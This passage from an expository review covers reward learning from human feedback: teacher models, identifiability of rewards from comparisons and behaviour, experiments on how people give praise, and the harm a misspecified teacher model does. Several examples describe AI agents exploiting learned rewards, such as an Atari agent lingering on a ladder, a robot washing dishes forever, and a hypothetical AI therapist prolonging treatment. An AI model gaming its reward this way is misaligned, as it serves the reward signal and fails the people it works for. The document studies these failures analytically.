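Here $G$ is the return of a whole course of events, and $\beta$ plays the same role as $\alpha$ above. Bayes' rule again gives the probability of each possible $G$.

| What the teacher does | Options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two clips | The two clips | The behaviour in the clip |
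| Demonstrates a task | Every way of doing the task | That way of doing it |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switches the robot off, or lets it carry on | Off, or nothing | Stopping on the spot, or finishing the plan |
| Praises or scolds | Praise, or a scolding | What the robot did, or what the teacher had expected it to do |

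The off switch shows why the options matter, because leaving it alone is also a choice. Suppose a robot is heading for a rug with a wet mop, and it starts with a 50 per cent probability that carrying on is 1 point better than stopping and a 50 per cent probability that it is 3 points worse. The owner watches and leaves the switch alone. With $\beta=1$, an owner who approves does this 73 per cent of the time and an owner who objects only 5 per cent, so the probability that mopping the rug is fine rises from 50 to 94 per cent. If the owner was in another room or couldn't reach the switch, there was no choice, and the robot should infer nothing from the owner's inaction. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that when nobody has listed the options, the learner has to guess them, and a bad guess can lead to a bad inference.

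People tend to reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a scolding is better evidence that the expected behaviour would have been preferable than that the actual behaviour was bad. The last row of the table reflects this. Instructions work similarly. A robot that stands still all day has obeyed "Do not go into the water", but somebody who wanted it to stand still would have said so. The formula accounts for this by including the instructions the person didn't give.

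If pieces of feedback are independent given the teacher's values, the learner can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also choose what feedback to ask for next. In Jeon and colleagues' test environments, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning.

### From percentages to returns

With only two options, the general formula becomes the one that most work on RLHF uses. If $A$ and $B$ are two courses of events, the teacher prefers $A$ with probability

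$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\beta\,[G(A)-G(B)])}.$$

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function of the difference in returns. The probability of choosing $A$ is 50 per cent when the returns are equal and approaches 100 per cent as $A$'s advantage in return grows. Developers can fit the curve by representing the reward function with a neural network and adjusting the network until the recorded choices are as probable as possible, as Van Roy (2025) describes in *Reward Learning*.

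The formula can be solved for the difference in returns. If $p$ is the share of comparisons that $A$ wins,

$$G(A)-G(B)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$ and the teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ 73 per cent of the time. The odds are about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so $A$ is worth about 1 more than $B$. If the teacher also prefers $B$ to $C$ 73 per cent of the time, $B$ is worth about 1 more than $C$. $A$ is then worth about 2 more than $C$, and the formula predicts that the teacher will prefer $A$ to $C$ about 88 per cent of the time.

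The learner can check that prediction. A teacher who makes mistakes in 27 per cent of comparisons, however much is at stake, would also choose $A$ over $B$ and $B$ over $C$ 73 per cent of the time, but would choose $A$ over $C$ only 73 per cent of the time. Passing the check shows only that some set of scores explains the choices, and those scores could still describe how tidy a photograph looks.

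### What comparisons settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what an unlimited amount of each kind of feedback would reveal. They call a reward function partially identifiable when several reward functions fit even unlimited data. When a noisily rational teacher compares fully observed courses of events, the choice probabilities determine the return function up to an additive constant.

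Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Each probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns, so unlimited comparisons reveal the difference in return between any two courses of events. If the learner sets one return to zero, it can calculate all the others. The choice of zero adds the same constant to every return, and therefore to every policy's expected return, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies. If the learner doesn't know $\beta$, it also can't determine the scale of the returns, but multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking either.

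When its two owners can see everything, the cleaning robot can tell them apart by their comparisons, even though their star ratings were identical. The owner who values cleaning at 10, hiding at 2 and doing nothing at 0 chooses hiding over doing nothing 88 per cent of the time, and chooses cleaning over hiding in all but about one comparison in 3,000. The owner who doesn't care where the mess goes, when comparing cleaning with hiding, chooses each equally often.

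The result depends on the teacher making mistakes. A flawless teacher who prefers $A$ to $B$ and $B$ to $C$ does so every time, which may reveal only the order. Suppose the robot can have $B$ for certain or toss a coin between $A$ and $C$. If a noisy teacher prefers $A$ to $B$ 73 per cent of the time and $B$ to $C$ 95 per cent, the returns are about 4, 3 and 0. The coin toss is worth 2 on average, so the robot should take $B$. If the percentages are swapped, the returns are about 4, 1 and 0, and the robot should toss the coin. A flawless teacher would give the same answers in both cases. Skalse and colleagues explain that noisily rational mistakes carry information because their frequency depends on how much is at stake. Given unlimited comparisons, a noisy teacher who only chooses between options reveals almost as much as one who writes down the exact return.

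### What stays open, and when it matters

Knowing the return of every whole course of events doesn't determine how the reward is spread along the way. Suppose one reward function gives the robot 10 for putting the mess in the bin. Another gives it 4 for picking the mess up, 6 for putting it in the bin, and −4 for putting it down anywhere else. If every episode ends with the robot empty-handed, both functions give the same totals, so no comparison of whole episodes can separate them. The general form of this change is called potential shaping,

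$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ attaches a credit to each state. Over a course of events the credits cancel except at the two ends. In the example, $\Phi$ is 4 while the robot is holding the mess and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma=1$.

This makes no difference while the task stays the same. But suppose the episodes become shorter, so that the robot often runs out of time on its way to the bin. Picking up a mess that it can't deliver is worth nothing under the first reward function but 4 under the second, so a robot that had learned the second would pick it up anyway.

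A new environment may also allow things that were impossible in the old one. If a stair gate was always shut during training, the owner never compared courses of events that went through it, so the learned reward for going upstairs could be anything. Otherwise, comparisons transfer fairly well. With the same discount factor and end points, potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, even if the probabilities of moving between states change.

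IRL from behaviour determines less about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that if each state has one best action, any positive reward for that action and zero for the others explains perfect behaviour. Noisy behaviour is more informative, because it also shows how close the other actions came. But Cao and colleagues prove that one number per state remains undetermined. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, there are 40 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so they provide only 30 independent numbers, leaving 10 undetermined. These correspond to how good it is to be in each state. The learner can't tell whether the teacher favoured an action for its immediate reward or because it led to a good state.

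Chance adds another ambiguity. Suppose a faulty machine gives coffee half the time and tea half the time, and the owner often presses the button. The owner may value coffee at 10 and tea at 0, or the reverse, since a press is worth 5 on average either way. If someone repairs the machine so that it always gives tea, the learner can't tell whether the owner will still want to press the button. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can assign any expected reward to an action wherever the new environment changes the odds of its outcomes. If the owner had also compared a morning with coffee to a morning with tea, the learner would know which drink the owner prefers.

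| Kind of data, without limit | What remains open | Best policy in the same environment? | Best policy in a changed environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational comparisons of whole courses of events | A constant added to all returns | Yes | Yes, if nothing newly possible matters and the end points and discount factor stay the same |
| Flawless comparisons | Often the spacing between returns | Not always | Not always |
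| Noisily rational behaviour | A number per state, and how reward divides among chance outcomes | Yes | No guarantee |
| Optimal behaviour | Any reward function with the same best actions | Yes | No guarantee |

The third column gives a reason not to overstate the ambiguity. Infinitely many reward functions may fit the data, but if the same actions are optimal under all of them, a learner that stays in the environment where it was trained can use any of them. The learner can also reduce the ambiguity by watching the teacher under different conditions. Cao and colleagues show that the teacher's behaviour under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. A teacher who stopped caring about the future would choose by immediate reward alone, which suggests why changing the discount factor helps to separate immediate reward from future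 reward.

Even a correct teacher model doesn't guarantee this much. The results above concern teachers who discount exponentially, so that each step of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Some people discount hyperbolically, with the steepest drop at the start, so they may plan to save but then spend. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) shows that the behaviour of such teachers generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy.

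Demonstrations have practical drawbacks too. Kaufmann and colleagues note that comparing attempts is much easier than producing a nearly optimal one. For example, a person who can't do a backflip can still recognise a good one. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

### What the favourable result assumes

The theorem about comparisons needs an enormous amount of data. If a teacher compares the same two courses of events 100 times and prefers one of them 73 times, sampling error alone leaves the difference in returns anywhere between about 0.8 and 1.2. Large differences are harder to measure. At $\beta=1$, a teacher makes a mistake about once in 22,000 comparisons if the difference is 10, and about once in 163,000 if it is 12, so telling these apart directly would take a very large number of comparisons. Comparing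 intermediate cases helps, because small differences add up to large ones. Real reward models mostly rely on a neural network to generalise from a few comparisons to many others. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that comparisons identify differences in reward only on the cases they cover, and concludes that RLHF can produce useful policies even if its reward function does not measure people's welfare.

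The theorem also needs a single, fixed set of values. Lang and colleagues assume one evaluator whose reward function doesn't change and whose mood doesn't matter. Suppose instead that half of the comparisons come from somebody who values $A$ at 2 more than $B$, and half from somebody who values it at 2 less. The first prefers $A$ 88 per cent of the time and the second 12 per cent, so $A$ is preferred in 50 per cent of the pooled comparisons. A learner that assumes a single teacher will infer that $A$ and $B$ are equally good, although neither evaluator values them equally.

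The teacher must see everything being compared, since otherwise the percentages reflect what the teacher believes happened. The choice rule must also be right, because it converts 73 per cent into a difference of 1. A rule that holds for whole courses of events can fail for the short clips used in practice. Van Roy gives the example of a robot looking for treasure. If the robot reaches the treasure in neither of two clips, both have a total reward of zero, and the rule implies that people will be indifferent, but a real person would probably choose the clip in which the robot gets closer. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that other available rules differ in how much of the reward function a learner can identify. Skalse and colleagues think any such assumption is unlikely to hold perfectly, since human demonstrations are rarely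 either optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

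## How do people give feedback, and how much harm does a wrong model of them do?

A learner with a correct model of its teacher can infer a great deal from comparisons alone. Real teachers don't behave quite as the standard models predict, and experiments with people show some of the differences. The harm this does depends partly on the size of the error in the teacher model, but also on which part of the model is wrong.

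### Praise as a message

A dog owner who hands out a biscuit may mean it as an incentive, so that the dog will do the same thing again to get another, or as a message that the dog has just done the right thing. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) designed a task to find out whether people expect a learner to respond to rewards as incentives or as messages.

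Each idea suits a different learner. If feedback is an incentive, the learner should collect as much of it as possible. If it is a message, the learner should use it to work out the target policy $\pi^*$, meaning the behaviour that the teacher wants. After a history $h$ of states $s_i$, actions $a_i$ and feedback $f_i$, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\pi^*\mid h)\propto P(\pi^*)\prod_i P(f_i\mid s_i,a_i,\pi^*).$$

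When the task is a single choice, such as pressing one lever, a teacher would give the same feedback on either view. The feedback would differ in tasks with several steps. In the experiments, a virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a grid of nine tiles and should reach a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top. The other four tiles are a garden, which the dog should stay out of. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) through scolding, doing nothing and praise to a few treats (+1).

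Imagine an owner who praises every correct step and scolds every wrong one. Leaving the garden corrects a mistake, so it earns praise too.

| Step | What the dog does | Response | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up the path | Praise | 0.5 |
| 2 | Goes further up the path | Praise | 0.5 |
| 3 | Turns along the path towards the house | Praise | 0.5 |
| 4 | Steps down into the garden | Scolding | −0.5 |
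| 5 | Goes deeper into the garden | Scolding | −0.5 |
| 6 | Steps out of the garden, back to the start | Praise | 0.5 |

The dog is back where it started and has gained 1 point. Walking straight to the house earns 2 points and ends the day. A dog that maximises reward and has ten steps will go round the loop first and finish with 3 points. If it has unlimited time and cares enough about the future, it will never go home. If the owner is relieved enough to give a treat whenever the dog leaves the garden, the dog can gain points even more easily by stepping in for −0.5 and out for +1, over and over.

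Ho and colleagues showed 39 people all 24 possible moves, each by a different dog. Feedback for the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. About nine in ten said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing, so most didn't think dogs ignore future treats. In this analysis, 17 people marked steps as right or wrong, much as in the table. Another 17 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one away from the house, so a dog could accumulate reward by walking back and forth. Only one person's feedback would have suited a reward maximiser.

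People might still withdraw the extra praise once a dog knows the task. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a dog that was scripted to seem to improve over eight days. On the last day, it still earned an average of +0.67 for walking the loop. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) gave 41 people a dog that performed perfectly for seven straight days. The average for the loop then fell to 0.19, which was not reliably different from zero, although people still rewarded each correct step. So teachers do reduce their rewards once a learner knows the task, but slowly.

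In the same paper, 180 people trained dogs that actually learned from their feedback. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and two treated feedback as messages. People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that treated feedback as messages consistently learned to enter the house. The others walked around collecting praise, and their trainers didn't respond by praising them less. A simulated teacher succeeded with every algorithm by punishing trips into the garden and steps backwards and rewarding only arrival at the house, but people didn't teach that way. The learners that treated feedback as messages also did better in two further experiments of the same size, one without random exploration and one with preschool children in place of the dogs.

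Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, explain why it helps a learner to read feedback as a message. A mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. The student keeps writing clearly after graduating, when the mentor no longer reads the work, although a learner that only wanted the praise would have no reason to.

These results come from online participants and a very small grid, but they count against standard RL from human rewards. They are only partly encouraging for learning values. A dog that interprets its owner's messages correctly learns which steps the owner wants but not why the garden is out of bounds, so it has to learn again if the owner plants flowers somewhere else.

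It can be risky for a learner to assume that people choose each message to teach as clearly as possible. Milli and Dragan's 2019 paper *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* compares literal teachers, who simply do the task well, with pedagogic teachers, who pick demonstrations that make the goal obvious. A learner that assumes a pedagogic teacher also draws conclusions from what the teacher could have shown and didn't, and these are wrong if the teacher was only doing the task. Milli and Dragan found that mistaking a literal teacher for a pedagogic one did more harm than the reverse. On data from real people, assuming a literal teacher worked better even when those people were trying to teach.

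### Points scored or progress made

Comparisons between clips have a similar problem. The usual formula goes by the total reward inside each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge how well the learner acted. They measure this by regret, here meaning how much of the available return a clip throws away. Let $V^*(s)$ be the return that the best policy can expect from state $s$. In an environment without chance events, a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_T$ has regret

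$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_0)-\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t+V^*(s_T)\Big].$$

The choice formula stays the same, except that the clip with lower regret is now the more likely choice.

Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Each clip has a total reward of −2, so the usual formula predicts that people will have no preference. The first clip has a regret of $-5-(-2-3)=0$ and the second has a regret of $-5-(-2-7)=4$, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 per cent of the time.

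To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people to drive a delivery van around a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. The experimenters had set these amounts, so they knew the true reward function. After removing participants who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. They scored each model by its average prediction error, which is 0.69 for a coin toss. The error was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, which means the models typically gave probabilities of about 54 and 57 per cent to the choices people made. Regret describes people better, but neither model describes them well. Some of the remaining error may come from inconsistency that no model could predict.

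The wrong model didn't always produce bad behaviour. When the researchers trained on large batches of these comparisons, both models led to nearly optimal driving, though with small batches the regret model did so more often. This is fairly encouraging, but the researchers had collected a second round of comparisons specifically to improve the summed-reward model's performance. Without them, its policies did worse than driving at random.

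More data doesn't always help either. If the clips are equally long, adding 2 points to the reward for every step raises both totals by the same amount and leaves the predicted choices unchanged. But the robot that lost a point per step now gains one, so if episodes end at the goal, its best policy is to avoid the goal and keep walking. Knox and colleagues point out that under the summed-reward model, no number of such comparisons can rule out this shift. Under the regret model they can, because changing which policy is best also changes which clips look like mistakes.

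### Means that look like ends

People's choices reflect what they expect to happen later, and a learner that ignores this will treat something they chose only as a means as if they valued it for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) illustrate this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a person who chooses vegetables over ice cream. That person may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. An assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

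A wrong model of human feedback can do much more harm than making a policy slightly inefficient. A dishwashing robot can illustrate their three-state mathematical example. The robot earns 0 points per step while it waits for dirty dishes, and there is a 1 per cent chance at each step that they arrive. Washing is noisy, so each step of it is worth −1 point to the owner. After one step of washing, the robot can finish the dishes, which is worth 100 points, and go back to waiting, or it can keep washing them indefinitely. If it always finishes after one step, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. If it never stops washing, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

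Now let the owner compare single steps with the future in mind. Marklund and colleagues assume that the owner scores a clip by its rewards plus the long-run value of the state where it ends, so the probability of choosing clip 1 over clip 2 is

$$\sigma\Big(\sum_t r_t^{(1)}+V^*(s_T^{(1)})-\sum_t r_t^{(2)}-V^*(s_T^{(2)})\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In a task that never ends, $V^*$ measures how much better a state is than others, relative to the best long-run average. If waiting has a value of 0, finished dishes come to about 99 and washing to about 97, because a robot that is washing is only one step from finishing.

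The learner uses the formula without the $V^*$ terms. When both steps start in the same state, the owner's choice depends on the values of the two end states, and the learner treats these values as rewards. Marklund and colleagues prove that the learned reward function equals $V^*$ plus a constant if there are unlimited comparisons of this kind and they link all the states. The robot therefore learns that washing is worth 97 points per step.

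| Policy | True reward per step | Learned reward per step | If washing had a learned reward of only 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the dishes each time | 0.97 | 1.9 | 1.03 |
| Wash forever | −1 | 97 | 5 |

In the last column, only the reward for washing is wrong, but the robot still washes forever. Any learned reward for washing above about 1 point, a hundredth of the reward for finishing, is enough to cause this, because the robot can collect the washing reward at every step but the finishing reward only once in about a hundred steps. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever high rewards are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding stage is easy to repeat. They have proved this only for the three-state example, and they acknowledge that real learned rewards won't be a neat mixture of reward and value.

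Something similar has happened in video games, though. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games using rewards learned from human feedback. In one game, Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Completing the level ends the game, but the agent can stay on the ladder indefinitely, so it stopped at the top rung and kept collecting learned reward. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Treatment starts by having the patient resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and builds up from there. A cured patient stops coming, so a therapist that has learned to treat each short success as good in itself may keep arranging them and never cure the patient.

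The robot would avoid this trap if it also took account of where each step started. Suppose it learned to reward a move from $s$ to $s'$ with $r+V^*(s')-V^*(s)$. This is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so the $V^*$ terms cancel around any loop. Another step of washing would then earn $-1+97-97=-1$. A learner can end up with rewards like these when people compare clips by regret and it mistakes their judgments for reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this case. Marklund and colleagues report that the mistake is harmless if the learner gets these rewards exactly right, since the best policy stays the same. But agents that learned them only approximately did poorly in a set of tasks with a definite end. A small error could be enough to turn a loop's small loss into a small gain.

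For chatbots, the choice between the summed-reward and regret models often matters less. Knox and colleagues show that the two predict the same choices when a person compares two complete answers to the same question and nothing follows, because both answers start from the same state and end the episode. The choice matters more when someone judges a reply partly by where it takes the rest of the conversation. A tutor's encouraging remark may get a high rating because it usually leads to a solved problem, and a system that learned to value the remark itself could keep encouraging the student without helping them solve the problem.

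### Which mistakes a choice rule survives

The dishwashing robot's owner differs from the learner's model of the teacher in one way. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask more generally which differences are harmless when a learner infers rewards from behaviour. They give the learner unlimited data, so it finds a reward function that perfectly explains the teacher's behaviour under its own, possibly wrong, model. They then check whether that function has the same best policies as the true reward function and, more strictly, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

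They apply these tests to the three most common choice rules. Under the first, the teacher always acts optimally. The second is the noisily rational rule. Under the third, maximal causal entropy, the teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for behaving randomly.

| Rule the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies intact | Errors that leave the whole ranking intact |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
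| Noisily rational | Any that leave the best actions the most frequent | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximal causal entropy | A wrong weight on the bonus, and others that are hard to describe simply | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

The second row shows why the noisily rational rule can work even though nobody follows it exactly. Suppose an owner values the bin 2 points above the cupboard but uses it only 60 per cent of the time instead of the expected 88. The robot infers an advantage of only 0.4 points, which is far too small but still favours the bin. When the robot has to weigh this advantage against others, it may rank imperfect policies wrongly. A wrong $\beta$ doesn't cause this problem because it rescales all the advantages equally.

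Even the second row offers no protection if the teacher's most frequent action isn't the best one. This can happen when the learner is wrong about what the teacher could have done. Say the bin is out for collection and the owner puts the mess in the cupboard. A robot that believes the bin was available will conclude that the owner probably doesn't mind hidden messes. The probability that the owner minds should stay at 50 per cent, but with the numbers used earlier for the owner's choices, it drops to 14 per cent after one evening and to less than 1 per cent after three. Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* and found that some kinds did no harm on average, while others led the robot to believe the opposite of the truth.

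Two further assumptions apply to every row: the learner must know how the teacher discounts the future and how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate prove that if either assumption is wrong, none of the three rules guarantees that the learner identifies even the best policy correctly. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also show that a small error in the discount factor can cause a large error in the learned reward. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error in the discount factor, for some reward functions the learner's answer is at a distance of 0.5 or more, which they consider very large.

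A loan shows how this can happen. A teacher with a discount factor of 0.99 values receiving the money at 1,000 and repaying it one step later at -1,010. After discounting, these cancel, so the teacher is indifferent to the loan. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.98 would explain that indifference by inferring that repayment is worth -1,020. If it then plans with the teacher's real discount factor, it will give up as much as 10 points to avoid a loan the teacher doesn't mind taking. With sums a hundred times larger, an error in the discount factor a hundred times smaller would cause the same loss. The large amounts cancel only at exactly the right discount factor, and published estimates of how people discount vary widely. Errors about the environment have a similar effect when large gains and losses cancel only if the learner has the odds of each outcome exactly right.

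Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the behaviour itself, whatever their cause. Suppose an owner prefers the bin to the cupboard by only 0.01 points and cares about nothing else. With $\beta=1$, this owner should use the bin 50.25 per cent of the time. If a slight habit lowers that to 49.75 per cent, the learner infers the opposite preference, which is at the maximum distance of 1 from the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that such reversals are possible under any teacher model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, as long as the learner allows for enough different reward functions.

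### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they begin with a negative result. They describe the reward function by a list of numbers $\theta$, and the learner picks the $\theta$ that makes the observed actions most probable. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a teacher who is arbitrarily close to the learner's model, but for whom the squared error in the learner's estimate of $\theta$ is more than half the largest that the range of $\theta$ allows. If that range is unbounded, the error can be arbitrarily large.

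The construction places tiny biases exactly on the observed actions. Suppose the data contain a driver turning the wheel by 12.04 degrees. The constructed driver has a very different reward function from the one the learner infers, but also has a sharp spike of probability at that angle, which makes the recorded action the most likely one. The spike is so narrow that it hardly changes the driver's overall behaviour. Turning the wheel by 12.05 degrees would be very unlikely for this driver. Hong and colleagues argue that real people aren't like this, which seems right, because people's habits don't line up with data that a researcher has yet to collect.

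Their positive result requires the probabilities of actions to change smoothly with the reward. The exact condition, strong log-concavity, says that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as $\theta$ changes, at a rate of at least some constant $c>0$. Informally, making chocolate more rewarding should never make someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla. If the true teacher and the learner's model both meet the condition, the learned $\tilde\theta$ and the true $\theta^*$ satisfy

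$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\le\frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^*(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how badly the learner's model $\tilde\pi$ predicts the real teacher $\pi^*$, averaged here over the states the teacher visits. With $c=0.5$ and a divergence of 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04. Halving the divergence halves this limit. Better psychology would then reliably produce better estimates of values, as people who work on teacher models hope.

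Hong and colleagues tested this in grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft. Small errors in the teacher model did not lead to large errors in the reward, either with several simulated biases or with a bias they derived from real people's demonstrations. They also give a simple navigation problem that violates their condition, so a designer can't assume the condition holds.

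Hong and colleagues apply their bound to short-sighted teachers and to teachers with mistaken ideas about the environment, the same errors that Skalse and Abate prove can be disastrous however small they are. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues' condition excludes the reward functions that the negative results on discounting and the environment depend on. If two different values of $\theta$ produced the same behaviour, then under strong log-concavity the value halfway between them would make every action more probable than they do, which is impossible because the probabilities have to add up to 1. Different rewards within the allowed family therefore always produce different behaviour. In the loan example, the teacher is equally indifferent to any sum of money on break-even terms, so rewards that differ in the size of these sums produce the same behaviour. Because behaviour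 doesn't reveal the sums, they can turn a tiny error about discounting into a large one about reward.

The two groups also measure error differently. When the owner prefers the bin by 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the two rewards are as far apart as possible on Skalse and Abate's scale, because they rank every policy in reverse. Hong and colleagues square the difference of 0.02, which gives an error of only 0.0004. Which measure is more useful depends on what the robot will do next. If it keeps choosing between the bin and the cupboard, the mistake does the owner almost no harm. If it moves to a setting where the same preference affects much larger outcomes, the reversed sign could matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and the true reward.

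Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function, which behaviour rarely picks out, and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. These are fair objections to treating the bound as a general guarantee, but designers can sometimes choose a family of reward functions that makes it more plausible. In an example from Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper, only one transition in the environment carries a reward. A wrong discount factor may then do no harm, because it no longer affects which policy is best. But the chosen family must also contain the true values, and a family simple enough to be safe may well leave them out.

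The bound also guarantees little when the teacher model is badly wrong. The dishwashing robot's owner almost always prefers stepping into washing to stepping into waiting. A learner that had the true rewards, −1 for washing and 0 for waiting, but assumed that people consider only immediate reward, would expect the owner to choose washing 27 per cent of the time. With a gap that large, the bound allows a large error in the learned reward, and Marklund and colleagues show that a large error does occur.

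Designers can also reduce the gap by changing how teachers respond. Knox and colleagues suggested using the interface to nudge people towards the choice rule that the learner assumes, and *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes up this approach. The approach is attractive because learning a reward function is simpler when people compare summed rewards. A company could train its paid annotators to ignore what is likely to happen after a clip ends. Ordinary users, who press a thumbs-up button for reasons of their own, would be much harder to train.

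## Can the learner discover the teacher's values and the teacher's errors at the same time?

Designers could let the learner work out the teacher model instead of training people to match one. The learner would watch what people do and infer both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. With enough data, it will learn how people behave, but there is a proof that behaviour alone can't determine how to separate their values from their errors.

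### Doing better than imitation

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sets aside the practical obstacles. He supposes that the learner has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and that it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem and considers even this wide open.

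With the table, the learner can imitate the person perfectly, so if the person plays chess badly, the learner will play equally badly. To do better, it has to know which entries are mistakes and depart from them. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair." Engineers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but that doesn't help here because every prediction is already correct.

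A crude error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving. Christiano doubts that it would be good enough for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that science alone will provide the answer, because on a principled account the human brain is probably optimising something like reproductive success, which is not what people mean by their values.

Real learners have much less than the full table, and they face a related problem. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model misspecification and inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that training rewards a model for predicting what it can observe, while values and beliefs are hidden variables. They imagine somebody who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal can predict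 all 100, but if it gets just two days wrong, it scores lower than the first. The two models make nearly the same predictions but lead to opposite kinds of help, since an assistant using the first would find the person more boring work.

One objection is that a closer look at how the person works would favour the correct model. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but they warn that models designed to capture an underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted worse than models that ignore it.

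They also ran a small simulation in which Alice has nine days to finish a paper and leaves it until the last day. One learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After watching her put the paper off for six days, it is very confident that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it. When she finally does the work, the learner attributes the whole sequence to noise and returns to roughly its starting estimate. A second learner allows for hyperbolic discounting and never becomes confident that the paper isn't worth the effort to her. It does better because its designers included procrastination among the possible explanations. The obvious next step is a learner that doesn't need to be given those explanations in advance.

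### Every set of values fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what goes wrong with that step. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The planner is the map from values to behaviour, so it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Feeding $R$ into $p$ gives a policy $p(R)$, and a pair $(p,R)$ is compatible with the person's actual policy $\pi$ if

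$$p(R)=\pi.$$

The learner already knows $\pi$ completely, as in Christiano's problem, and has to find the right pair.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner satisfies $p(R)=\pi$. The proof takes $p$ to be the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it is given. Observing behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

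A Bayesian learner runs into the same wall. To judge how well $R$ explains the behaviour, it has to average over planners:

$$P(\pi\mid R)=\sum_p P(\pi\mid R,p)\,P(p).$$

The sum is undefined without prior probabilities $P(p)$. If the learner treats all conceivable planners as equally likely, the sum is the same for every $R$, so the learner can infer nothing about $R$ from the behaviour. New environments help with the ordinary ambiguities of IRL but not with this one, because an unrestricted planner can do anything in each new environment. The worst-case bound that Everitt and colleagues proved for corrupted rewards also applies.

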